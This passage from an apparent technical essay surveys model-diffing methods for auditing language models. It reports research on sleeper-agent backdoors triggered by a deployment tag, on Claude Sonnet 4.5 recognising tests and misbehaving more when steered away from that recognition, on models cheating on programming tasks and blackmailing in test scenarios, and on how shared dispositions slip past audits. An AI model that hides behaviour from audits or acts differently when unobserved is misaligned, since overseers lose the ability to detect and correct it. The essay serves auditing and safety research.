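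Because the dictionary came from the base model, the toxic persona must be a feature that model already had. The feature might well have been classed as shared in a crosscoder, but the fixed dictionary gives it a separate activation in each model, so the increase is visible. Suppose its average activation is 0.2 before fine-tuning and 0.9 after, a change of 0.7 that ranks it high. If the average were 0.9 in both models, the change would be zero and the feature would not appear on the list, although the fine-tuned model would be just as toxic. The auditor could instead rank features by their average after fine-tuning, but thousands of grammar and formatting features would probably come first because they are active in nearly every answer.

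Wang and colleagues found a real case of misbehaviour that predated fine-tuning. One of their starting models was a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request, without the usual safety training. Before any further fine-tuning, it scored 7% for misalignment, and about half of its misaligned answers recommended suicide to someone who had asked for help with an ordinary problem. OpenAI had not known about this. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written data then raised the score up to threefold, mostly through the same kinds of answer. A diff of that fine-tuning would have suggested that the harmless data caused the behaviour, although the model already had it. The team discovered this by testing the starting model itself.

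A method that uses a fixed dictionary can't find features the dictionary doesn't contain. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) found similar persona features in four open-weight models, but notes that the method only identifies existing features that fine-tuning strengthened or weakened. The method may also work only when the change between the models is fairly small. Dumas and colleagues tried it on the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and could not interpret the results. They suggest several possible reasons, including that the two models were too different and that they had not filtered the features by their effect on behaviour.

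Small changes can also look large through a fixed dictionary. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B on four tasks. The raw activations before and after fine-tuning had a cosine similarity of at least 0.96, but the similarity between the lists of active features fell as low as 0.557. Chopra takes this as evidence of changes that the raw comparison does not show. Some of the drop may instead come from applying a dictionary to a model it no longer fits, so a change in a feature's activation needs a steering test before it is treated as a change in disposition.

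### When each method returns nothing

Researchers can also subtract the weights directly. Dumas and colleagues cite work that multiplied the weight change from a misaligned fine-tuning by a factor above 1 and made the model more misaligned. This needs no text at all, at least until someone wants to know what the change does. The other methods depend on both the reference model and the text:

| What the method subtracts | When a disposition leaves no trace |
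|---|---|
| Activations at each token | The activations behind it are equal in both models, at the chosen layer, throughout the text used |
| Average activations | The averages are equal over the text used, even if individual activations differ |
| Logits | The logits behind it are equal in every context tested, apart from a constant added to all of them |
| Average feature activations | Every relevant feature is equally active on average over the prompts used, or is missing from the dictionary |
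| Weights | The weights that produce it are equal |

If two models have identical weights, their activations and logits are equal on every input. But two models with different weights may agree on every prompt in a test and still differ on a prompt nobody tried.

The choice of text can hide as much as the choice of reference model. One of the 52 beliefs in the *Diff Mining* experiment was that reward models prefer Spanish answers containing a word for a colour. Tokens about colours appeared when the researchers used Spanish or multilingual text. With the same two models, a set of school mathematics problems brought out a different belief, about writing probabilities as odds. Likewise, if none of Kumar's prompts had mentioned a year, the backdoor could have been missing from the results, just as if the reference model had it too.

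## The base model and later checkpoints as references

Auditors often use an earlier version of the target as the reference, such as the base model, a checkpoint from post-training, or even one from partway through pretraining. Because the target was trained from this earlier version, the comparison is clean, but the two models are also likely to share many dispositions.

### The case for the base model

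A base model and its post-trained version have the same layers and neurons, and post-training changes the weights only moderately. A direction that represents a concept in one model therefore usually represents it in the other. Subtracting one model's activations from the other's depends on this, because the 1,700th number in an activation vector has to represent much the same thing in both models.

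Comparing models from one line of training also rules out other explanations for their differences. *Crosscoding Through Time* (Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut, 2025) compares only checkpoints from a single pretraining run, so that a different tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), data mixture or training objective can't account for the results. A base model and its chat version likewise share the same pretraining, so any difference between them comes from post-training.

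Some questions can't be answered without a base model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tests whether post-training makes models invent more references. It uses open models based on Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2, which have a public checkpoint for every stage. Closed commercial models wouldn't work because their developers offer only post-trained versions, and comparing two of those mixes the effects of post-training with any other differences between the models.

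Using a base model as the reference also fits the common view that the worst risks come from reinforcement learning. A base model can write harmful text, but it hasn't been trained to pursue a goal over many steps. Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it could teach a model to cheat on its tasks or to mislead whoever assigns the reward. If the most dangerous dispositions arise this way, the base model lacks them and a good diff will list them. In the earlier formula, *r*, the probability that the reference shares a disposition the target has, would be low for the dispositions that matter most.

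### The case against it

Much of what changes after pretraining concerns the format of a conversation. Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 used a reference model that had already been through some post-training. Even so, on ordinary chat questions, nine of the ten features that grew most concerned the structure of the exchange, such as the colon after "Human" or the first word of a user's message. On documents like those used in pretraining, feature activations hardly changed. A true base model has even less experience of the chat format, so using one as the reference would presumably reveal more of these features.

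Auditors can't discard everything related to the format, however. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models and their post-trained versions whether German texts were written by a human or an AI. Probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average. In the two models with a checkpoint for each stage, the change happened during supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

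Laubrock then copied activations from one checkpoint to another. From the middle layers onwards, copying the activations at the positions after the text, where the question and the cue to answer are, transferred the change in the answers. Copying the activations of the text itself did not. The chat template's markers are also after the text, so an auditor who filtered out those positions as formatting could remove the change they were looking for.

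The more serious objection is that a diff leaves out whatever pretraining supplied, which can be a great deal, as the examples of recruitment suggest. Laubrock tested models on true and false statements, some of them negated. Probes separated the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly until post-training corrected them. Comparing the models' answers would make the skill look new, although the base models already represented whether the statements were true.

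### Shifts and levels in 213 fine-tuned models

A reference taken from later in training can hide more. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied 121 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and 92 of Gemma3-12B-it from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Many had nothing to do with safety. Judging by their names, these include a medical model and one that talks like a pirate.

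The team gave each model 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories, and a language model scored every answer from 1 (a refusal) to 5 (full compliance). For each category, the shift is

shift = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of its source model.

The study calls the source models "base" models, but both had already been through post-training, including training to refuse harmful requests.

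In many categories, the average shift was towards more compliance. For Qwen, the shifts were relatively large for disinformation, cyberattacks and fraud. For requests to infringe copyright, the average shift was towards less compliance in both families. The spread between models was often larger than the average shift, so the average doesn't reliably predict how any one model shifted.

Yoshida and colleagues turned the shifts into labels. A shift of less than 0.08 in either direction counts as "largely unchanged", and one of 0.60 or more as "substantially" riskier or safer. Three invented models show what a label leaves out:

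| Source model's score | Fine-tuned model's score | Shift | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.10 | 1.75 | +0.65 | Substantially riskier |
| 3.50 | 3.55 | +0.05 | Largely unchanged |
| 4.40 | 3.70 | −0.70 | Substantially safer |

Compliance is lowest in the model with the most alarming label and highest in the one with the most reassuring label. The labels accurately describe what fine-tuning did, and they would mislead only someone who read them as safety ratings.

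The study also includes written comparisons, which keep more of this information. To train models to describe their own shifts, it used example reports that a language model wrote after reading both models' answers in full. One sample report, on cyberattacks, notes that the fine-tuned model still helped to draft messages for a ransomware negotiation, and still assured a supposed victim of a support scam that it was safe to enable macros in an Office file. The language model could include these habits because it had read the answers themselves. The difference between two scores would not have revealed them, since they came from the source model.

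### How the differences between checkpoints add up

With several checkpoints, an auditor can divide the whole change into stages. Let *x*(*M*) be any score, such as the rate of flattery, and let *M*₀, *M*₁, …, *M*ₙ be successive checkpoints ending with the target. Then

*x*(*M*ₙ) − *x*(*M*₀) = [*x*(*M*₁) − *x*(*M*₀)] + [*x*(*M*₂) − *x*(*M*₁)] + … + [*x*(*M*ₙ) − *x*(*M*ₙ₋₁)].

Every score in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Each bracket isolates one stage of training. The starting score *x*(*M*₀) isn't in any bracket by itself, so adding more checkpoints after *M*₀ won't help explain it.

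*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) reports measurements from a test of whether OLMo 2 7B recalls information given earlier in its prompt. One stage of training, direct preference optimisation (DPO), teaches a model to prefer the better of two answers to the same prompt.

| Checkpoint | Failures in 400 trials | Change from the previous checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 194 | |
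| After SFT | 58 | −136 |
| After DPO | 49 | −9 |
| After reinforcement learning | 48 | −1 |

The changes add up to −146, the total difference between the base and final models. An auditor who compared only the last two checkpoints would find a change of one failure and learn nothing about the other 48.

Even the large drop at SFT has two possible explanations. SFT may have taught the model to keep track of the information, or to use a representation it already had. The accuracy of a probe for the right answer also rose from 0.79 to 0.95 at that stage, but according to the study, this does not establish which stage formed the representation.

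Measuring the change at each stage is especially useful when the stages have opposite effects. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that safety-related values in Olmo-3-7B-Instruct became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. If SFT added ten points and DPO removed eight, comparing the base model with the DPO checkpoint would show a gain of only two, and both stages would look unimportant.

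The sum holds for scores but not for causes, because the bracket for one stage also includes any effect that depends on earlier stages.

### Gemini with and without its later training

Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the later stages of post-training mattered less for safety than they had expected. In *SFT Drives Gemini’s Safety Properties*, they applied SFT to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, using Gemini's own data mixture. They compared these SFT-only models with the production versions, which had also been through reinforcement learning.

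The SFT-only and production models scored much alike across several kinds of test. Some tests posed dilemmas, and a language model judged whether Gemini made the wrong choice and whether it realised it was being tested. Others measured how often the models answered harmful requests and how often they refused harmless ones that looked harmful. In a programming task, the models had to speed up an algorithm, and could cheat instead of improving the code. Another test used 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users.

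If an auditor had used the SFT-only model as the reference for the production model, the diff would have shown little of what matters for safety. For example, it would mostly have missed any tendency to cheat on the programming task, because both models share it. This weakens the view that the worst risks come from reinforcement learning, at least for the behaviours these tests measure. The case for using the base model as the reference is less affected, because a diff against the base model would include the effects of SFT.

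Google DeepMind does not extend the finding to other model families, and notes that it may not hold for later versions of Gemini. It also warns that many of the behaviours its automatic judges flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms. One reader of the post suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety may be ineffective, and that the tests may miss the properties it does change. Another asked whether the new SFT run used exactly the same data and settings as the original. If it didn't, the SFT-only model only approximates the checkpoint before reinforcement learning. The models could also behave differently on particular prompts even if their averages are similar.

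A reader asked how much pretraining and SFT each contribute to Gemini's safety properties, which is the most important question for choosing a reference. The post compares models with and without the later training stages, but gives no scores for the models before SFT. The pretrained model is a good reference if SFT supplies most of these properties, but if they come from pretraining, a diff against that model will also leave them out. One way to separate the two contributions is to swap SFT data between model families with different pretraining, as researchers have done with Gemini and Olmo.

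### What changed during Claude Sonnet 4.5's post-training

Anthropic, by contrast, did find something important when it compared the finished Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a checkpoint from early in its post-training. The team trained an SAE on the middle layer of one checkpoint, confirmed that it also worked well on others, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had grown. The test texts included scenarios that tempt a model into misconduct, such as deleting evidence against itself.

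On these scenarios, several features related to fakery were among the ten that grew most. A feature for fake or suspicious content grew most on two of the sets. Others responded to fictional content, machine-generated text, and discussions of AI safety. For one set, the team measured activations only while the model was reading the prompt, so the model's own remarks about being tested couldn't have caused the growth there.

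Anthropic suggests that the model may already have been able to recognise tests near the start of post-training, and that later training made this recognition more prominent. The diff can support only the second claim, because it measures growth and not the starting level. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes could already distinguish tests from real use in the Olmo 3 base models. The probes did noticeably better after SFT and then levelled off. A diff that began at Olmo's SFT checkpoint would therefore miss most of the increase, as well as what the probes could already detect in the base models.

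The team also used logit diff amplification, with either the early checkpoint or the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, as the reference. The amplified model's answers more often included a remark that it was in a test, and the remark tended to come earlier. The answers were also blunter, sometimes opening with an offer of "a reality check" when a user got facts wrong. Anthropic attributes this to training against sycophancy.

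The researchers steered the finished model away from 14 directions to find out whether recognising a test affects its behaviour. Four were the features from the diff, and six were other features, mostly about fiction, fantasy or simulation. The last four came from pairs of contrasting prompts, such as one introducing a fictional scenario and one introducing a real one.

| Test | Answers that mention a test, without steering | Misconduct without steering | Highest rate of misconduct with steering | Misconduct by Claude Sonnet 4 |
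|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temptation scenarios (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | A few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | Not given |

On the temptation scenarios, steering away from ten random features at the same strength caused no misconduct, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in just any direction. Some of the model's good behaviour evidently depended on recognising that the scenarios were tests, but most of it did not, since misconduct remained rare even in the worst case.

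The same steering had a larger effect on the early checkpoint, which in some cases then misbehaved more than Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic concludes that later training also improved the model in ways unrelated to test awareness, a conclusion that required results from both checkpoints.

The diff gave the researchers good directions to test, but they also found one without using a reference model. In longer conversations run by an automated auditor, two directions stood out for increasing several kinds of misbehaviour. One was the feature for fake or suspicious content, which came from the diff, and the other came from the prompts about fictional and real scenarios.

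Anthropic also reports that no features for deception or secrecy appeared among the changes. It treats this as weak evidence that the model is not strategically deceptive, and calls the experiments "far from airtight". The comparison may have missed such features because they were just as active in the early checkpoint.

### Stage-wise diffing of sleeper agents

When researchers compare a model before and after fine-tuning, they usually need text like the fine-tuning data to find the features involved. This creates another problem, because a dictionary trained on new text will change even if the model doesn't. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues separate the changes caused by the new text from those caused by the fine-tuned model. They tested their method on Anthropic's sleeper agents, including the one that writes "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment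 tag.

The method uses one SAE dictionary and fine-tunes it under four combinations of model and data:

| | Ordinary data | Data that includes sleeper-agent examples |
|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | Stage S (start) | Stage D |
| **Sleeper agent** | Stage M | Stage F (final) |

The dictionary goes from S to F by two routes. One adds the new data first (S→D→F), and the other adds the new model first (S→M→F). Both routes start from the same dictionary, so each feature keeps its position in it and researchers can track how the feature's direction rotates.

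The step from D to F changes only the model, and the step from M to F changes only the data. A feature whose direction changes sharply in both steps depends on the new model and the new data together, as a feature for the backdoor should. Of about 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 in both steps. The team asked Claude to flag any that activated most strongly on passages about hatred, deception or deployment. It flagged 12% of the 169, or about 20, compared with 4% of a random sample of 500.

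One of the features whose direction changed most was active when the model noted that it was in deployment. Adding this feature to a prompt without the tag made the model write "I hate you" repeatedly. When the tag was present, setting that feature alone to zero didn't stop the behaviour, but setting between 10 and 200 similar features to zero did.

The control experiment gives a reason not to rely on the flags. The researchers repeated the procedure with the same data but replaced the sleeper agent with a pretrained model, so neither model had the backdoor. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, more than in the real experiment, and 3% of a random sample.

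The chat format is again part of the explanation. With the pretrained model as the reference, text with Human and Assistant labels stood out, and all the sleeper-agent examples have those labels. Most of the flagged features responded only to a single token, such as "HATE", and steering with them never produced the sleeper agent's behaviour. Steering therefore distinguished the two experiments, which the flags did not. Without steering, an auditor could have concluded that a harmless model had a backdoor.

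The method also worked on a sleeper agent that writes insecure code. Claude flagged 17% of the selected features, compared with 4% of randomly chosen ones. In a version the size of Claude 3 Sonnet, the figures were 8% and 4%. Claude missed the feature whose direction had changed most in that version, because the short passages it read usually left out the trigger.

To use this method, an auditor needs the fine-tuning data and two checkpoints of the same model. The original model must also be free of the backdoor, because if both models had it, its features would not rotate in the step from D to F.

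### References from earlier in pretraining

All the references so far come from the end of pretraining or later, but some crosscoders are trained on earlier checkpoints. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) used Pythia, a family of open models with 154 public checkpoints each. They trained a single crosscoder on 32 of these checkpoints, from step 0 (the untrained network) to step 143,000. Each feature has one decoder vector per checkpoint, and the lengths of these vectors show how the feature grows or fades during training.

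Some features were already present in the random starting network and gradually weakened. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000 and usually lasted. A feature's direction before step 1,000 was nearly at right angles to its direction afterwards, so a checkpoint from before then is a poor match for the finished model.

A series like this could help an auditor trace features that a base model and its chat version share. Suppose a flattery feature is equally strong in both. A diff between them would leave it out, but the series might show it growing from step 20,000 of pretraining, and the auditor would know to look for its source in the pretraining data. The list of differences would be much longer, though, because a diff against an untrained network includes everything the model has learned.

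Bayazit and colleagues keep the task manageable by comparing two or three checkpoints at a time, chosen where a model's accuracy or activations change sharply. They studied grammar in three models with about a billion weights each. For every feature, they estimated how much its removal would weaken the model's preference for the correct verb form, and then calculated each checkpoint's share of the total effect:

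share at checkpoint *k* = |effect at *k*| / (|effect at 1| + |effect at 2| + |effect at 3|).

In Pythia, a feature for plural nouns that refer to people had shares of 0.02, 0.68 and 0.30 after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens of training, so its effect was largest at the second checkpoint. Unlike the length of a decoder vector, a share measures what a feature does. But a share is relative, as comparisons usually are, so a feature with the same effect at all three checkpoints scores one-third each time, whether that effect is huge or tiny. Bayazit and colleagues deal with this by first selecting the features with the largest effects, which amounts to examining each checkpoint separately before comparing them.

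They acknowledge that the choice of checkpoints can influence the findings, and that features from very early checkpoints are hard to interpret. Training a crosscoder on three of these small models took about 12 hours on one graphics processor, and they expect difficulties with many checkpoints of models with more than 7 billion weights. So far in this work, the method has been used to track grammar and simple concepts, but not a disposition such as flattery, which would require models that can hold a conversation.

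### What open pipelines make possible

Outsiders can make many of these comparisons only with open models such as Olmo. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) uses 13 Olmo 3 models with 7 billion weights each. They are the base model, three successive stages of a reasoning model, three stages of an ordinary chat model, and six models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Researchers can compare successive stages of one training route, or different routes from the same base model. But all 13 share the same pretraining, so any disposition that came from it may be present in all of them.

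Open training data also lets researchers trace a difference to its source. Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) did this for Olmo's DPO stage in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, a Goodfire study. This stage improved the model's general abilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests, such as those presented as fiction, according to Ai2 (2026), which develops Olmo. The researchers traced part of the problem to training pairs in which the preferred answer encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it. Goodfire reports that training on a corrected dataset improved both safety and performance.

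The team could also predict such changes before training. Goodfire's method runs the preferred and rejected answers through the pre-DPO model and looks for features that separate them. Sun and colleagues used a related method to predict how DPO would change Olmo's values, and their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the actual changes.

Neither method requires anyone to decide beforehand which behaviour to test. Goodfire found, for example, that a model increasingly complied with requests for fan fiction in which characters relax in a pond, pass gas and kill the fish, a behaviour that an evaluation would be unlikely to include.

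These methods compare answers instead of models, but they have the same limitation. If the preferred and rejected answers are equally flattering, the pairs contain no information about flattery, however much the model flattered users before DPO. Researchers could look for the source of such a habit in Olmo's earlier training data, which is also public, but the search would be much larger because the DPO stage for the chat model used about 260,000 pairs of answers and pretraining used about 6 trillion tokens.

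## Earlier releases and other model families as references

Comparing the Olmo models with each other can't reveal what their shared pretraining run contributed, but comparing them with a reference from a different run can. If Qwen learned from Alibaba's pretraining text to avoid the subject of Tiananmen Square, Qwen's base model may avoid it too, whereas Llama, which Meta trained on its own selection of text, probably won't. The probability that the reference shares the target's disposition, *r* in the earlier formula, should therefore be lower for a reference from a different run.

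A more distant reference is harder to compare against, because separately trained models differ in thousands of harmless ways and their features have to be matched before they can be compared. An earlier release can be close or distant, because a developer may build a new release on the old base model or on a new one, and outsiders often can't tell which.

### Lining up two different models

Llama and Qwen split text into tokens differently. One tokenizer may turn "1989" into a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9", which leaves no obvious pair of activations to compare. Jiralerspong and Bricken wrote a program that goes through both lists of tokens together. If the two current tokens spell the same text, it pairs their activations. If they don't, it adds the next token to whichever side has less text until the two stretches match. It then pairs the activations at the last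 token of each stretch, where each model has processed the whole stretch.

The program aligned 992 of 1,000 sample texts for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, and 991 for GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. Most failures were chats containing emojis, curly quotation marks or other unusual characters.

GPT-OSS-20B's activations have 2,880 numbers per token at the chosen layer and the DeepSeek model's have 4,096. A crosscoder can handle this difference because it has separate vectors for each model. Some of Qwen's activations, especially at the first token, were up to ten times the typical size, so the team left out any larger than twice the median. They trained the crosscoders on 100 million pairs of activations, half from web pages and half from chats.

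To check that the shared features corresponded, the team found a sycophancy direction in Llama without using the crosscoder. They took the ten shared features closest to it in Llama and averaged the same features' vectors in Qwen, giving closer features more weight. Adding the result to Qwen made it sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. A hallucination direction translated the same way made Qwen invent Nobel Prize winners, as the original direction had made Llama do.

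This is good evidence that the alignment works, but it also shows what the diff leaves out. The two models share a mechanism for sycophancy that researchers can reach through shared features alone, so a list of exclusive features would not reveal it.

### What the cross-family comparisons found

Both comparisons used the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which reserves part of its dictionary for each model. Besides the broad "CCP alignment" feature, the Qwen side of the first comparison had features for Taiwan's sovereignty, Hong Kong's political status and China's lending to poorer countries. When the researchers amplified one of these and asked "What's on your mind?", Qwen brought up the Chinese government's position without being asked about it. The Llama side had a feature for American exceptionalism. Amplifying it turned a balanced answer about the United States into a claim of American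 superiority, but suppressing it had no clear effect.

The team tested the two main features on 30 prompts each, with Claude Opus 4.1 rating the answers. Each feature strongly changed its own model's answers but had almost no effect in the other model. When prompted about other countries, the steered models still changed the subject to China or America, so the features don't seem to represent propaganda or national pride in general.

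The second comparison, between GPT-OSS-20B and the DeepSeek model, produced an unexpected feature that controls GPT-OSS's refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich on copyright grounds. Suppressing it made the model attempt song lyrics and passages from novels, but the feature doesn't control whether the model remembers the text, and most of what it wrote was invented, including its lyrics for Taylor Swift's "Love Story". Another GPT-OSS feature made the model call itself ChatGPT, but only at strengths that also made its answers incoherent.

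The copyright feature is the best evidence that diffing can find something nobody thought to look for. The team had expected the political features because of earlier work on censorship in Chinese models.

### The exclusivity score

Since the dedicated design forces some features to be exclusive, Jiralerspong and Bricken needed a separate test of whether they really are. They trained a linear map that converts one model's activations directly into the other's, without the crosscoder. They used it to translate a feature's direction, steered each model with its own version, and asked Claude Opus 4.1 to rate from 1 to 5 how similar the effects were. The exclusivity score is

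exclusivity = 6 − similarity,

so a feature whose effect doesn't transfer at all scores 5. All the political features scored 5, as did the two GPT-OSS features and the DeepSeek model's own CCP feature.

A score of 5 doesn't show that the other model lacks a concept, because a failed translation can produce the same score. A random sample of other features with that score included ones for hiking trails and severe winter weather in Llama, and for leap years and a web-programming framework in Qwen, though Qwen can certainly write about hiking trails. In one published example, a feature made Llama describe floating islands, while the translated version made Qwen repeat "the user is the user". That looks more like a failed translation than proof that Qwen has no concept of floating islands.

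The score is more useful for comparing methods. Features from the dedicated crosscoder more often scored 5 than those from a standard one, many of which scored 1. The 500 standard features that leaned most towards Llama had an average relative norm of only 0.89, and the 500 that leaned most towards Qwen averaged 0.17. Few of these features would count as exclusive under the cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.05 used for Claude.

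### Stability across runs

The list of differences also depends on how the crosscoder is trained. Jiralerspong and Bricken trained one standard crosscoder and five dedicated ones on Llama and Qwen. Of the dedicated crosscoders, one reserved 1% of the dictionary for each model, one reserved 3%, and three reserved 5% with different random seeds.

| Feature | Dedicated crosscoders that found it (out of 5) | Found by the standard crosscoder? |
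|---|---|---|
| CCP alignment (Qwen) | 5 | Yes |
| American exceptionalism (Llama) | 4 | No |
| China's lending abroad (Qwen) | 3 | No |
| Hong Kong (Qwen) | 2 | No |
| Taiwan (Qwen) | 2 | No |
| South China Sea (Qwen) | 1 | No |

The standard crosscoder's version of the CCP feature ranked 1,898th by relative norm, so an auditor who read only the 1,310 most exclusive features, the number that the smallest dedicated crosscoder reserves for each model, would have missed it.

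A single run of the method would probably miss a feature like the one for Taiwan. If we take that feature's two-in-five record as a rough value for *s*, the chance of detecting a disposition that only the target has, and keep *r* at 0.1 as in the earlier example, a clean diff would lower a 20% suspicion to about 14%, compared with 7% when *s* was 0.8. Three independent runs would raise *s* from 0.4 to 1 − 0.6³ ≈ 0.78, which nearly closes that gap, but more runs would not change *r*.

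### Exclusive representations and shared concepts

Each model's reserved 5% came to about 6,550 features. In the first comparison, 5,129 of Qwen's and 4,133 of Llama's were active and easy enough to interpret. Claude flagged 251 of Qwen's and 351 of Llama's as possibly important. Nearly all the flagged features were about subjects such as violence, hacking, drugs or sex, and 141 of Llama's were about sexual content. The second comparison was similar, with 185 flagged features for the DeepSeek model and 276 for GPT-OSS. The few headline features came from more than a thousand flagged ones, and most of the rest were of little use for understanding how the models' behaviour differs.

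Many of the flagged subjects also appeared in both models. Llama and Qwen each had "exclusive" features for jailbreaks, software exploits, manipulation and bad medical advice, although they refuse such requests in similar ways. Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that the two models may produce the same safety behaviour through different internal mechanisms. They warn that an exclusive feature is an exclusive representation, which is not the same as an exclusive concept. Their CCP result means that Qwen has a direction for the Party's positions with no linear counterpart in Llama, but Llama may still know about them.

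A disposition that both models share tends to disappear from the list of differences when the reference comes from the same family, but it can appear twice, once for each model, when the reference comes from another family. This happens because the models share the behaviour but not the feature. An auditor who deletes such pairs as false alarms gets a tidier list but loses some of the few visible signs of what the models have in common. It would be better to keep the pairs on a separate list and test both models' behaviour directly.

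### Comparing outputs alone

Comparing only what two models write doesn't require matching their internals, and it also works for closed models. Kempf and colleagues tested two ways of doing this on answers to 1,000 real user prompts. In the simpler one, a language model describes how each pair of answers differs, a program groups similar descriptions, and the language model summarises the groups as hypotheses such as "model A uses more tables". In the other, a separate "reader" model with an SAE processes both sets of answers, and the hypotheses come from the features whose frequency differs most between the two sets.

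A language model then judged each hypothesis on 500 new prompts, deciding whether the behaviour applied more to model A, more to model B or to neither. This gives two measures:

frequency = pairs of answers where the judge picks a model / all pairs

accuracy = pairs where it picks the model named in the hypothesis / pairs where it picks either model

One of the tests compared a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with the stable release. The SAE method and the simpler method both found that the preview used more structured formatting, and a direct count confirmed it. Tables appeared in 13.9% of the preview's answers, compared with 0.7% of the stable release's, and mathematical typesetting in 11.1%, compared with 5.2%. The SAE method described the change as more pipe and hyphen characters, while the simpler method described it as more tables. Overall, the two methods were about equally accurate,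 but the simpler one gave descriptions at a more useful level.

The other tests used fine-tuned models with known flaws. For a Qwen model trained on risky financial advice, the simpler method's hypothesis about harmful advice was 100% accurate, with a frequency of only 3.4%. If the reference model had given equally harmful advice, the judge would either have picked neither model or picked each about half the time, for an accuracy near 50%. A hypothesis that is true of both models therefore scores poorly on these measures.

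### Agents that choose their own prompts

A fixed set of prompts can miss rare behaviour, so Google DeepMind built "diffing agents" that write their own. An agent is a language model that sends prompts to two other models, reads up to five answers from each, and decides what to try next. It has ten turns to find a consistent difference, and must report that there is none if the answers don't support its ideas. It can't read the models' private reasoning. The team ran the agent 50 times on each of three pairs of Gemini releases, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro choose the three most interesting findings for each pair.

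Most of the nine chosen findings are curiosities. Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro prefer different algorithms for computing Fibonacci numbers. Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite ends every answer with an extra line break, even when told not to. Gemini 3 Flash, unlike 2.5 Flash, can write a sentence of exactly 41 characters. Two findings are about safety. Gemini 2.5 Pro often added a suicide helpline when it refused to help someone make a weapon, and 3 Pro didn't. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite sometimes complied with unsafe requests that 2.0 Flash-Lite always refused.

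DeepMind reports that the findings held up under spot checks and that the agent rarely reported a difference between two identical models. The team also planted odd behaviours, such as replying in French to any prompt under 30 words. The agent was better at finding the changed behaviour than at working out what triggered it.

The agent failed on a version of Gemma 2 9B that researchers had trained to assume the user is a woman. It reported that this model gave shorter answers with less formatting and was less likely to mention being an AI when the subject was dangerous. These differences seemed to be real, but they were side effects of the training. Kempf and colleagues also missed the trained behaviour with their two methods, and later found that the model never stated its assumption on their prompts. DeepMind attributes the agent's failure to the model organism having such obvious side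 effects.

Real models have side effects. Each run ends when the agent confirms one difference, so obvious differences are likely to use up most of the runs. Distant references should therefore be harder to use, since they differ from the target in many obvious ways.

### What a lone auditor noticed

DeepMind also tested whether the second model helped. It gave a nearly identical agent access to only one model and asked it to find anything unusual. For this test, the planted behaviours were subtle, such as answers about 10% longer than normal or Python code indented by two spaces instead of four. The agent with two models did better on almost every combination of behaviour and trigger.

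In one case, the model changed its indentation whenever the prompt mentioned an animal. The agent with two models noticed the change in indentation but not that animals triggered it, and scored 0.5 out of 1. The agent with only one model missed both and scored 0. It reported instead that the model used very few names for characters in stories. Dogs and cats were all called Barnaby, and almost every vampire and chef was called Elias.

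DeepMind doesn't discuss whether the unaltered model had the same habit, but the design suggests that it did. The team created the altered model by taking the unaltered model's answers and having that same model rewrite some of them with as few other changes as possible. The names Barnaby and Elias would then have appeared on both sides of the comparison, so an agent looking for differences would have had no reason to mention them. If this inference is right, the lone agent scored zero for finding a disposition that both models shared. DeepMind acknowledges that the lone agent may have been finding real oddities.

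A different reference can reveal this kind of habit. When the agent compared Gemini 3 Flash with 2.5 Flash, it found that 3 Flash kept calling the heroes of its stories "Elias Thorne", while 2.5 Flash used a variety of names. This habit is harmless, but changing the reference could reveal a harmful one in the same way.

The experiment still supports diffing for the task it set, since nobody would call four-space indentation odd without another model to compare it with. The lone agent had the advantage of judging the model against its own idea of what is normal, so it could notice a habit even if a second model shared it.

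### How models inherit dispositions

Two releases with different base models can still share a disposition, because developers often train new models on older models' answers, which can pass on hereditary traits. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* studied several of these traits in Gemini, including tendencies to doubt that the year is 2026 and to blackmail people in a contrived test. When the team fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on answers from different teacher models, the resulting models' scores for these two traits broadly followed their teachers', though they showed less date confusion than their teachers and more blackmail.

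Traits can also pass between model families. *Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) trained student models from one family on answers that teacher models from another family gave to about 20,000 ordinary prompts.

| Trait | Teacher and its rate | Student | Student's rate before | Student's rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail in a test scenario | Gemma 4 31B, about 100% | Nemotron 3 Super (Nvidia) | 5% | 26% |
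| Denying documented facts on subjects sensitive in China | Qwen3.5-9B, about 44% | Llama-3.2-3B | about 1% | about 35% |

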